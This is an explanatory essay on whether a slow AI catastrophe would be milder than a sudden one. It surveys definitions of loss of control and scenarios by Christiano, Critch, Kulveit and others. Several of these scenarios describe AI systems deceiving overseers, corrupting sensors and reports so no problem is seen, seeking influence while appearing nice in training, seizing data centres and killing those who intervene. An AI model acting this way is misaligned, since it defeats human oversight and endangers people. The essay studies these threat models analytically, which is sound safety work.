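# Does a slow AI catastrophe mean a milder one? Speed of onset and severity of outcome

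## Two separate claims about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a disaster for humanity as a whole, caused either by what AI systems do or by what people can no longer do once they depend on them. Researchers have described many versions. In some, one system far more capable than any human takes power within days. In others, companies, governments and households hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, and after a few decades humans no longer run much that matters.

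The impression that a slow handover to AI would be milder than a sudden coup combines two claims. The first is that humans would lose control slowly and in plain view. The second is that the loss would be only partial, and people could recover from it. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Any claim that slowness makes a partial loss more likely needs a further argument, which people seldom spell out.

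### What the terms mean

Loss of control has no agreed definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is stricter. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, whose definition *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

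After losing control of AI, people may regain it at an extremely high cost, or they may be unable to regain it at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even the outcomes of a permanent loss would vary in severity and would not always include extinction. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the founding literature of AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a capable system either under human control or outside it. The paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree, in both severity and timing. The definitions all describe a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter.

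*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure and trust in the systems' judgement. This can happen without any system rebelling.

Disempowerment is a wider idea, in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It can happen even while every AI system obeys its owner, if the owners are few and no longer need anyone else's work or consent. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have described gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces humans step by step in the economy, the state and culture, with no coordinated seizure of power.

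The most severe term is existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions include extinction and futures in which people survive with almost none of that potential. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, though he did say that "very little remains". Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, concluded that a permanent loss of some smaller share of humanity's potential falls outside the definition and needs another name.

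Two of the remaining terms, takeoff and onset, concern speed and are easy to confuse. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Onset is how fast, and through what steps, a catastrophe unfolds. A fast takeoff could precede a slow onset if AI became vastly capable within a year and people then spent forty years handing their affairs over to it. A slow takeoff could also end in an abrupt seizure of power once a system became strong enough.

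Severity is how much is lost by the time the catastrophe ends. It is only meaningful on a stated scale, such as lives, influence over decisions, or the value of the whole future. A loss is recoverable if the people affected could later undo it. Even a very severe loss can be recoverable. For example, Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade among "endurable" risks because humanity could eventually recover, though he insisted that it would be horrible. A modest loss can also be permanent, for example if humans gave up a tenth of their influence and never got it back. Bostrom contrasts "endurable" with "terminal", which covers victims who are either dead or irreversibly crippled, so his distinction combines severity and recoverability.

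### Four combinations

Pace and outcome make a two-by-two table. Bostrom's paper has an example for every cell, although he chose them to illustrate other distinctions.

| | Partial outcome | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | India and Pakistan fight a limited nuclear war. Cities die, and humanity keeps its future. | A badly programmed superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device. |
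| **Slow onset** | A stifling religious or cultural "dark age" spreads over the whole world, lasts for generations and then passes. | An advanced civilisation evolves, step by step, until hardly anything that people value is left in it. |

Only one of these involves AI, but AI versions of the others are easy to invent. In the fast and partial case, AI systems running payments and fuel deliveries fail together across a continent over a weekend. Many people die, and engineers need a year to restore the systems. In the slow and partial case, a country spends thirty years handing its courts and welfare offices to AI systems, comes to dislike the result, and takes back the courts but not the welfare offices. In the slow and total case, the same handover continues in every country, through the police, the army and the legislature, until no human holds a position from which to take anything back.

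The last two stories could look exactly the same for the first twenty years or so. During that time, someone living through either one couldn't tell from its pace how it would end.

The four cells are not necessarily equally likely. The table shows only that "slow" does not by definition mean "partial". Anyone who claims that slow catastrophes tend to stop part-way has to argue for it from facts about institutions, technology and human behaviour.

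### Slow total loss in the older theory

The idea that we could slowly lose everything we value goes back at least to 2002, when Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, humans survive but never develop into what he called posthumanity, a far more capable successor civilisation. In a shriek, a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then changes in a direction that leads "gradually but irrevocably" to the complete or near-complete disappearance of the things we value.

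Bostrom thought two of the whimpers he could name had significant probability. One was that evolutionary competition would erode human potential or core human values. The other was conquest by aliens, which counts as a whimper because it could be slow. Human civilisation might by then stretch across so much space that even a violent conquest would take a very long time, though the slowness would not help the people conquered.

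He also drew a practical lesson from the evolutionary case. The process might take very long to play out, but near-term choices could decide whether it begins, and it might then be difficult or impossible to stop. In that case, the point of no return, after which humans can no longer reverse the decline, would come soon, long before the damage.

Bostrom's classification shows that theorists had a category for slow total loss more than twenty years ago, but it is not evidence that AI would cause such a loss. His whimpers happen to posthuman civilisations, over periods far longer than the decades in current AI scenarios, and he listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks.

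*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and adding that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, the point where we failed. Kasirzadeh interprets this as describing sudden, cataclysmic events, and contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse.

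But a decisive event need not be abrupt, and Ord's other remarks make it unlikely that he meant abruptness. In a passage on climate change that Convergence Analysis quotes, he worried less that humanity would end this century than that present actions would all but lock in a later disaster. In that case, he wrote, this century could still be the time of the existential catastrophe. When he estimated risks over the next hundred years, he dated disasters with delayed effects by their point of no return. He even allowed for catastrophes in which nothing appears to go wrong, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compared these to parents choosing not to educate a child, who does not suffer immediately but may be permanently harmed.

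Ord's wording does exclude separate misfortunes that are bad in total but never reach a point where the loss of potential becomes final. It allows the approach to that point to be slow, the decline after it to be slow, and the point itself to pass unnoticed. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis arguably fits Ord's wording, since its long build-up ends in a triggering event.

The awkward case is a perfectly smooth decline, in which the prospects for recovery get a little worse each year and no year stands out. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs several definitions, and one of them handles this well. Take the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the ways it might go, weighted by their chances. Call it E₁ at an earlier time and E₂ at a later one, and let E₀ be what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. An existential catastrophe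 occurs between the two times if

E₁ − E₂ > α (E₁ − E₀),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. Nothing in the formula limits how far apart the two times may be.

An example with invented numbers shows how small losses can add up to an existential catastrophe under this definition. Suppose E₀ is zero and each year of growing dependence on AI removes 5% of the remaining expected value. After fourteen years about 49% remains, so the period as a whole qualifies as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. If α is 90%, it takes forty-five years. In both cases, no single year's loss comes near the threshold.

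### From "slow" to "partial" in three links

The reasoning that joins the two claims has three links:

1. People notice a slow decline while it is under way.
2. What they notice, they can still correct.
3. Their correction stops the decline at a level that holds.

This reasoning is sensible for most dangers, but each of its three links can fail while the other two hold. Bostrom observed that human attitudes to risk come from long experience with epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, which happened many times and left survivors who learned from them. Trial and error works when the errors are survivable. Slowness ought to help too, because it gives people more time to see trouble and act.

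People may fail to notice a decline because it does not have to hurt. The uneducated child in Ord's example has no complaint. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose scenario Convergence Analysis quotes, expected that there might be no single point at which people collectively recognise that things have gone wrong. They could have every legal and technical means of reversing course and never see a reason to use them.

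Correction can fail even when everyone knows that things are bad. Greaves illustrates this with a thought experiment called "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms. Its members reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes, but they cannot, because powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent. Only the dictators' inner core knows this. The resistance members have noticed nearly everything else, but they lack correction capacity, the means to reverse a loss of influence, and they can find that out only by trying.

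The third link can fail even after a correction has worked. A government might ban AI systems from one kind of decision, only for the same pressures to bring them into another. Or it might win back some authority and lose it again ten years later. This is why Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk is a zigzag. The dips stand for local recoveries, while the fragility of the whole system keeps rising.

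Modest doubts about each link also add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a fairly hopeful person gives each of the three links an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones have held, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. Total loss would not necessarily follow if a link failed, because a decline might stop for reasons unrelated to anyone correcting it.

Much practical work aims to make the first two links hold. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening. She and her co-authors propose a framework for tracking warning shots (limited AI accidents or misdeeds that reveal a larger danger in time to act) and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return. This plan depends on the warnings coming early enough, which slowness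 alone cannot guarantee. In Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, the point of no return comes near the beginning, long before much damage is visible.

### The opposite error

Many sudden disasters are limited, so people can also go wrong by assuming that a sudden catastrophe will be total. The Boxing Day tsunami, which Greaves uses as an example of an ordinary catastrophe, struck quickly but did not threaten humanity's future. The small nuclear war in the table would not threaten it either.

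Bostrom's superintelligence does destroy everything, but only because he assumes, in addition to speed, that its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to annihilate humankind. An equally fast system without that power would still fail violently, but the damage would be limited to what the system could reach.

A faster takeoff leaves less time for correction, so correction is less likely to keep the loss partial. Concluding that the loss would be total also requires assuming that nothing else would have limited the damage. Knowing that takeoff will last months helps a forecaster estimate how much time people might have to respond. The severity of the loss depends on what the AI systems could reach, what they would do with it, and whether anything would hinder them.

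## How the best-known slow scenarios end

Researchers have described several slow AI catastrophes in some detail, but it can be hard to tell how they end. The writers mostly wanted to explain how things could go wrong without a sudden coup, and some described the final state in only a sentence or two.

### Christiano's whimper

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) set out to replace the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. His account has two parts, whose endings he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". Bostrom had used the same words for two of his classes of existential risk, but his whimper requires a posthuman civilisation, whereas Christiano's happens to ordinary human society.

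The whimper scenario arises because people can measure progress toward some goals but not others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no equally simple way to tell what works. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes persuasion much more powerful without doing the same for good advice.

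As AI systems take over more of society's work, they pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A police force wants less crime, but an AI system can reduce the number of complaints more easily, and eventually does so by hiding failures and coercing citizens. An investor who tries to do good with his profits is surrounded by advisers who manipulate him into thinking he has succeeded. For a while, people catch such failures and respond with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so AI systems take over that work too, again pursuing something easy to measure.

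Life in the meantime is not obviously bad. People do get richer for a while, and educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether AI systems serve worse purposes than corporate shareholders or corrupt officials did. Some countries may try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano gives no dates for any of this. There may be no single moment when people recognise the failure. According to a 2021 comparison of seven AI takeover scenarios, the whimper also has no discrete point of no return. The AI systems' goals gradually gain influence over the future at the expense of human goals.

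The whimper scenario ends with humanity spreading through the stars, but its present values are only one fairly weak force among many. The 2021 comparison includes a rough guess of even odds that AI systems would leave some humans alone, though mostly disempowered. The measures in this scenario are detailed and well chosen, so AI systems could hardly exterminate people without the deaths being recorded. Any survivors would depend on those measures for their lives, since they would have little power left to protect themselves.

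### Christiano's bang

The bang scenario starts from the same world and adds AI systems that try to expand their own influence. During training, developers search through huge numbers of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keep those that score well. An influence-seeking policy would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. Favouring systems that seem nice doesn't solve the problem, because seeming nice then becomes an influence-seeker's best strategy.

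At first these systems are useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Meanwhile people grow more dependent on automation. Christiano places the point of no return where they could no longer recover if many systems failed together. After that point, influence-seeking systems have less incentive to behave as intended, because they gain more from securing influence after a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions.

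He expected the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the strain, which worsens the disturbance and causes more systems to fail. Frightened people also make mistakes. The event might look like an ordinary disaster while it is happening, but it leaves behind influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated to remove. People could also lose control without any destruction. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

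In this scenario, a slow build-up leads to an abrupt and permanent loss of control. Christiano describes a "rapid phase transition" from the "whimper" world to a much worse one.

The claim that nobody could recover is the weak point. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, replied that a catastrophe might not need much coordination, since many military commanders in China's Warlord Era became warlords at around the same time without it.

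Dai also suggested that influence-seeking systems might not bother to take what humans still had if they expected to gain most of the universe anyway. He thought this would be almost as bad, because humanity would lose nearly all of the future it could have had. But it would be far milder than the bang when measured by lives lost.

Ngo later reread Christiano's post and became less confident in the scenario. He found that it didn't distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one. For example, he wanted to know whether AI systems would have to control armies or if controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. The complaint is fair, because Christiano explains why many systems might fail together but says much less about why people could never rebuild.

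### Whether the whimper ends in a takeover

Christiano's description of the whimper stops before any AI system uses force. Dylan Matthews, who wrote up the post for Vox, took that to be the end of the scenario. He wrote that the scenario "doesn't precisely envision human extinction" but "envisions human irrelevance", in a passage that the researcher Carl Shulman copied into the comments on Christiano's post.

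Shulman blamed the mistake on Christiano's wording, which he thought systematically misled readers into believing that robot armies would never seize the world. In his view, AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling or building military forces that even a united humanity could not defeat. The word "influence" added to the confusion because Matthews took it to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant it to include control of the military. Shulman agreed that it was useful to explain how the world gets onto a bad path, but he wanted equal clarity about where the path leads.

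Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state. He agreed that robot armies were an important part of the "bang" scenario and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. He partly defended the "whimper" scenario, arguing that developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people. For example, they could train systems to take actions whose predicted results would look acceptable on video, and he argued that those videos would still look fine when humans first lost control.

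But that period might be short. "I agree there is a robot takeover shortly later in objective time", he wrote, meaning calendar time. He suggested an interval on the order of a year, depending on how early things went wrong. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) in 2050, he remarked, it's not clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He called his account of the whimper misleading about the length of this period, and thought the line about spreading through the stars was the most misleading part.

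He had focused on that brief period because it was the last time people could have prevented the outcome. He also worried that stories about killer robots make the problem look too easy. Readers tend to look for a goal that would stop AI systems from killing everyone, and he thought finding one was not the important or interesting part.

This exchange makes the whimper poor evidence that a slow decline stops part-way. The irrelevance that Matthews described is a stage before a takeover, and perhaps a brief one. In a later remark that another reader added to the thread, Christiano said that the problem would become locked in mainly through misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems gather power for ends that people don't share. That may be why the whimper has no separate point of no return. Shulman went further and argued that such intermediate states are unstable.

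A takeover still wouldn't have to kill everyone. In the same thread, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve enough of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) to avoid catastrophe. His median failure was also a partial success, in which people at least avoid overt disasters, such as AI systems killing them, for a long "subjective" time. That could be a short time by the calendar if AI systems were thinking and acting very quickly.

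On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he roughly estimated that if people failed at alignment as badly as possible, humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential, though he "wouldn't go all the way to 100". He also gave a much lower figure of 10% or 20%, which was the average loss after allowing for the chance that alignment goes well. A future with many human survivors could still count as a nearly total loss on this scale, because the loss is measured against what humanity could have become.

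### Automated economies that nobody can stop

In 2021 Christiano published another story, about a society that handles AI more competently than he expected and loses anyway. AI systems run its factories, manage its investments and design its weapons. People soon stop understanding how this works, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether their savings grow and their cities stay safe in war games.

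Early on, people get some nasty surprises. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and the drones corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine. People penalise this behaviour, install more sensors and check the auditors' work, and these fixes work for a long time.

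But the repairs also train AI systems to make sure that nobody reports a problem. The systems can do that by preventing problems or by controlling the reports, and controlling the reports is much easier for sufficiently capable systems. At the end of the story, they corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of permanently good news. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene, and every human ends up dead or totally disempowered.

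For part of the story, people could still shut everything down, though a country that did so alone would give up its military standing. People lose this option gradually as they come to need AI systems even to tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons. Watchdogs keep raising alarms, but people can no longer tell the real ones from the bogus ones and grow numb to both. The final breakdown doesn't surprise experts who think about it, because they never had a way to build sensors that could keep up.

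Christiano centred the story on a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which AI drives technological change too fast for humans to follow. He guessed that the real interval would be between three and thirty years. He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. That is a good reason to prefer a slow takeoff, but only because it would make the ending less likely. He didn't suggest that people who failed to solve the problems in thirty years would face a milder ending than people who failed in three.

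The Production Web, a scenario in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), describes a similar economy that comes to a harsher end. Companies adopt AI software to help managers make decisions, then find that it can do almost all of the managers' work. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another because they can close deals faster than humans. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

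Goods become plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to win a legal case against the companies because competition policy judges them by consumer welfare. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually people become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

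Critch tells this story three times. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and strict countries have to relax theirs or lose significance. Some people ask for a shutdown, but their governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on which company or ministry gives way to it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out the individual steps.

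Critch put no date on the extinction in these stories, but he later did so for a very similar process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes his prediction. He placed most of the risk between 2030 and 2040, and the deaths of the last surviving humans between 2040 and 2050.

Critch also wrote a fast version, in which several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months and divide the Earth between them. People prosper in the first year and are thoroughly dependent by the second. Later they die out, as they do in the slow version, for lack of the same resources.

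One reader of the post asked why automated production should harm people. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and produce about as much, and its shareholders would presumably want to survive. If so, competition explains why humans stop running the companies, but extinction also requires AI systems with bad goals.

Goals matter in a similar way in the 2021 comparison, which orders the whimper, Christiano's later story about sensors, the Production Web and the bang by how far the AI systems' goals depart from what people want. The further the goals depart, the earlier the point of no return comes, because the systems can take control with less skill when fewer of their own measures would register the harm. None of the four scenarios involves a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The whimper leaves some humans a better chance of survival because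 of what its AI systems are trying to do, not because it unfolds at a different pace.

### Decline without a takeover

A slow catastrophe may not require AI systems to seize anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this in six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and economies currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
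3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of control, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift at once, humans would probably end up disempowered, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

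The second claim explains why they expect such a severe ending. Governments, markets and ideologies have done terrible things to people, but they have always needed people to function. A dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. A state funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, whereas states funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Ideologies that ruined the communities that held them usually disappeared with those communities. This dependence on people has limited how bad things could get and for how long, but AI could remove that limit by doing the work instead.

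Nobody in this account has to want the result. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, and states do so to keep up with rival states. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take them. Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

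Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for the loss of human influence. They say it could be "effectively irreversible", and they list the search for tipping points among the research still to do. Their possible endings range from a rich humanity with hardly any say to one that can't meet its basic needs, and they consider extinction plausible. Their argument gives more support for a fall in human influence than for how far it would fall. Claims 2 to 5 explain why influence would decline, but the decline could level off, and the case for a complete fall depends on the more tentative sixth claim. They think people can still intervene, although they know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

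In Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the severity of a similar decline depends on how long it lasts. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a "systemic control loss" in which competition leads organisations to delegate more and more to AI systems, until those systems make society's central decisions. Most people might then lead barely tolerable lives, or live reasonably well but miss out on much better futures. Bales says either outcome could be an existential catastrophe if it persists. He says the same of an extreme concentration of power in a few states or companies.

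He also explains how this kind of drift could still end in a takeover. AI systems that already held almost all the power would not need to be especially capable or ambitious to seize the rest, and people would be worse at recognising the danger and agreeing on a response.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm", in which neither humans nor AI systems end up in charge. It is set in 2040, after more than a decade of rapid and poorly managed automation. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated news has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household appliances. Society has survived each of these problems so far, but together they have left it fragile.

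Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots spread. People have learned to distrust what they see and hear, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. As in Christiano's bang, years of build-up end in a rapid breakdown, but here no AI system needs to seek influence for itself.

Kasirzadeh's "decisive" and "accumulative" risks are two causal pathways to existential catastrophe, though the labels might suggest that only the first is total. The decisive pathway starts with one superintelligent system whose effects spread everywhere and accelerate, while the accumulative one starts with many AI systems, each of which disrupts only particular parts of society at first.

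In discussing regulation, Kasirzadeh mentions a "weaker interpretation", on which the accumulated harm is a catastrophic risk and not an existential one, though she doesn't develop it. The hypothesis requires an unrecoverable collapse, but in the perfect storm scenario that illustrates it, recovery is "extremely challenging" and an irreversible collapse is only a possibility.

### Total, open and recoverable endings

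The table includes Christiano's later clarification of how the whimper ends.

| Scenario | What drives it | How long it takes | When it becomes irreversible | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's whimper | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure | No dates; perhaps a year from loss of steering to takeover | No discrete point before the takeover | AI systems in control; some humans may survive |
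| Christiano's bang | Training produces AI systems that seek influence | A gradual build-up, then a rapid cascade | When people could no longer recover from many systems failing together | Powerful AI systems that nobody can remove |
| Christiano's 2021 story | AI systems make sure that nobody reports a problem | About three years in the story; he guessed three to thirty | Gradually, as people lose the ability to check what AI systems do | Humans dead or totally disempowered |
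| Critch's Production Web | Companies compete to produce more | A few years to replace the workers; no date for extinction | Before people are certain of the danger | No humans |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | AI replaces human work and thought throughout society | No timetable | At some unknown tipping point | Humans without influence, possibly extinct |
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Many AI harms weaken society together | More than a decade, then a rapid collapse | Possibly after the cyberattack | A collapsed civilisation that may never recover |

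The Production Web and Christiano's 2021 story both end in total loss. The bang ends in a permanent loss of control, though Christiano doesn't say how many people would survive. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a permanent loss of control is likely if nobody intervenes. The whimper leaves open whether some humans survive, and the perfect storm leaves open whether civilisation recovers.

None of the six scenarios has a recoverable ending. Kasirzadeh's weaker interpretation comes closest, but it has no story of its own. This agreement doesn't show that most slow declines end in disaster, because the writers were looking for ones that do. They had no reason to describe a decline that people reverse, such as a country handing its courts to AI systems and later taking them back. Critch set out to tell stories in which humanity dies out, and Bales says he is interested in the scenarios where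 AI goes most severely wrong. Christiano thought the outcome of his 2021 story was worse than the one he expected.

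## What counts as a partial outcome

In a partial catastrophe, people lose some of what they have and keep the rest, but the term is uninformative without a scale for measuring the loss. Losing a tenth of the population, a tenth of income or a tenth of humanity's say over the future would be very different events. Writers on AI risk use at least five scales: deaths, living standards, the share of control that humans keep, how long the loss lasts, and how much of humanity's long-run potential survives.

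Two hypothetical outcomes show how much a severity ranking can depend on which of these scales is used. In outcome A, nobody dies and living standards double, but humans permanently lose 99% of their control over the world. In outcome B, a tenth of humanity dies and people lose control of everything that matters, but they regain all of that control after thirty years.

| Scale | Outcome A | Outcome B | Milder outcome |
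|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | More than 800 million | A |
| Living standards | Double | Probably much lower for decades | A, at least for the first thirty years |
| Final share of control | 1% | 100% | B |
| Persistence | Permanent | Thirty years, though the dead stay dead | B |
| Long-run potential kept | 1% or 91%, on two ways of valuing resources | Nearly all | B |

Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would probably choose A as the milder outcome, and someone who cares mostly about the distant future would probably choose B. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact. Knowing the speed of onset wouldn't settle the disagreement, because A would score the same on all five scales whether it came about through fifty years of delegation or a bloodless coup in one afternoon.

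### Deaths and living standards

Deaths are the easiest of these losses to count, but a death count leaves out how the survivors live and what they can still decide. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. B's death toll would be more than a hundred times that threshold. A could qualify only through disruption, and people whose incomes had just doubled might not consider the disruption severe.

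Kulveit and colleagues describe a range of possible endings to gradual disempowerment and use living standards to separate two of them. In one, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep plenty of wealth and purchasing power while their share of economic influence shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of output, but people can live on investments, government payments or a universal basic income. The economy grows quickly, and its apparent health may hide people's loss of influence.

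Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output today, so most production depends on what people choose to buy. At the end of relative disempowerment, almost all economic activity would serve AI operations instead. Kulveit and colleagues imagine vast computing facilities running calculations that humans can't understand, for goals unrelated to people.

Absolute disempowerment is worse because people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy still looks rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities unaffordable. The economy might also become so specialised in serving AI that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need.

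Outcome A is a case of relative disempowerment. For example, if the economy grew 200-fold while the share that serves humans fell from 100% to 1%, people would have twice as much as before.

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", even if the quality of life never falls below today's level, because humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards ends of its own choosing. This loss is relative to what people could have had. If they go from 1 unit of resources to 2 when they could have had 200, their living standards rise, but they still miss out on 198 units. How much those units would have been worth depends on how value grows with resources.

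### Share of control

A figure like "1% of control" is less precise than it sounds, because there is no agreed unit of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, commanding other things matters only as a means for people to do what they want. The paper gives the example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry even after a great harvest.

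They list four things that someone needs in order to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- helpers or subsystems whose own goals fit well enough with the main one

Each of these can fail partly as well as completely, so control comes in degrees.

By this definition, the people in outcome A may be better off than the 1% suggests. They can feed themselves, see their friends and plan a holiday, perhaps more reliably than people can today, but they can't decide where civilisation goes. Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control and observe that people can lose control at a lower, less crucial level while keeping it at higher ones. Outcome A is the reverse case, and a single percentage can't show at which level people lost control.

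The percentage that humans keep also doesn't show who holds it. Chin and colleagues stress that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. If humans keep 1%, everyone could have a small say, or the forty people who own the AI companies could have a large say while nearly everyone else suffers a total loss.

The word "share" can also mislead by suggesting that AI systems gain whatever humans lose. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone. If faulty AI systems wrecked the power grids of several countries, people there could achieve far fewer of their goals, but no AI system would have gained anything.

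Chin and colleagues summarise Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Outcome A is mostly disenfranchisement, since people can still get most of what they want for themselves. People living through the thirty bad years of outcome B might well suffer all three.

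### Whether people can regain control

Official definitions of loss of control disagree most about persistence. The definition in the European Union's code of practice, quoted earlier, includes nothing about regaining control. However, an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with the most advanced models, lists characteristics that help companies identify systemic risks, and one is that the harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse". "High velocity" is a separate item, so a risk can have either without the other.

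The International AI Safety Report includes recovery in its definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this phrase did not settle whether a case counted if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* revised the wording to include extremely costly recoveries.

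Under the new wording, outcome B could count as a loss of control even though people recover completely. The 2026 edition also notes that the hypothesised scenarios vary in how severe and widespread their effects are, and in how quickly they appear.

The section on loss of control in the safety report's 2026 edition deals only with active cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. Passive loss of control is left to a section on human autonomy, which covers it only in part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) differs on both its wording and its scope. It keeps the older phrase about "no clear path" and explicitly includes people passively ceding control. If outcome A came about through decades of delegation, it would fit the Singapore definition but fall outside the safety report's main discussion of loss of control.

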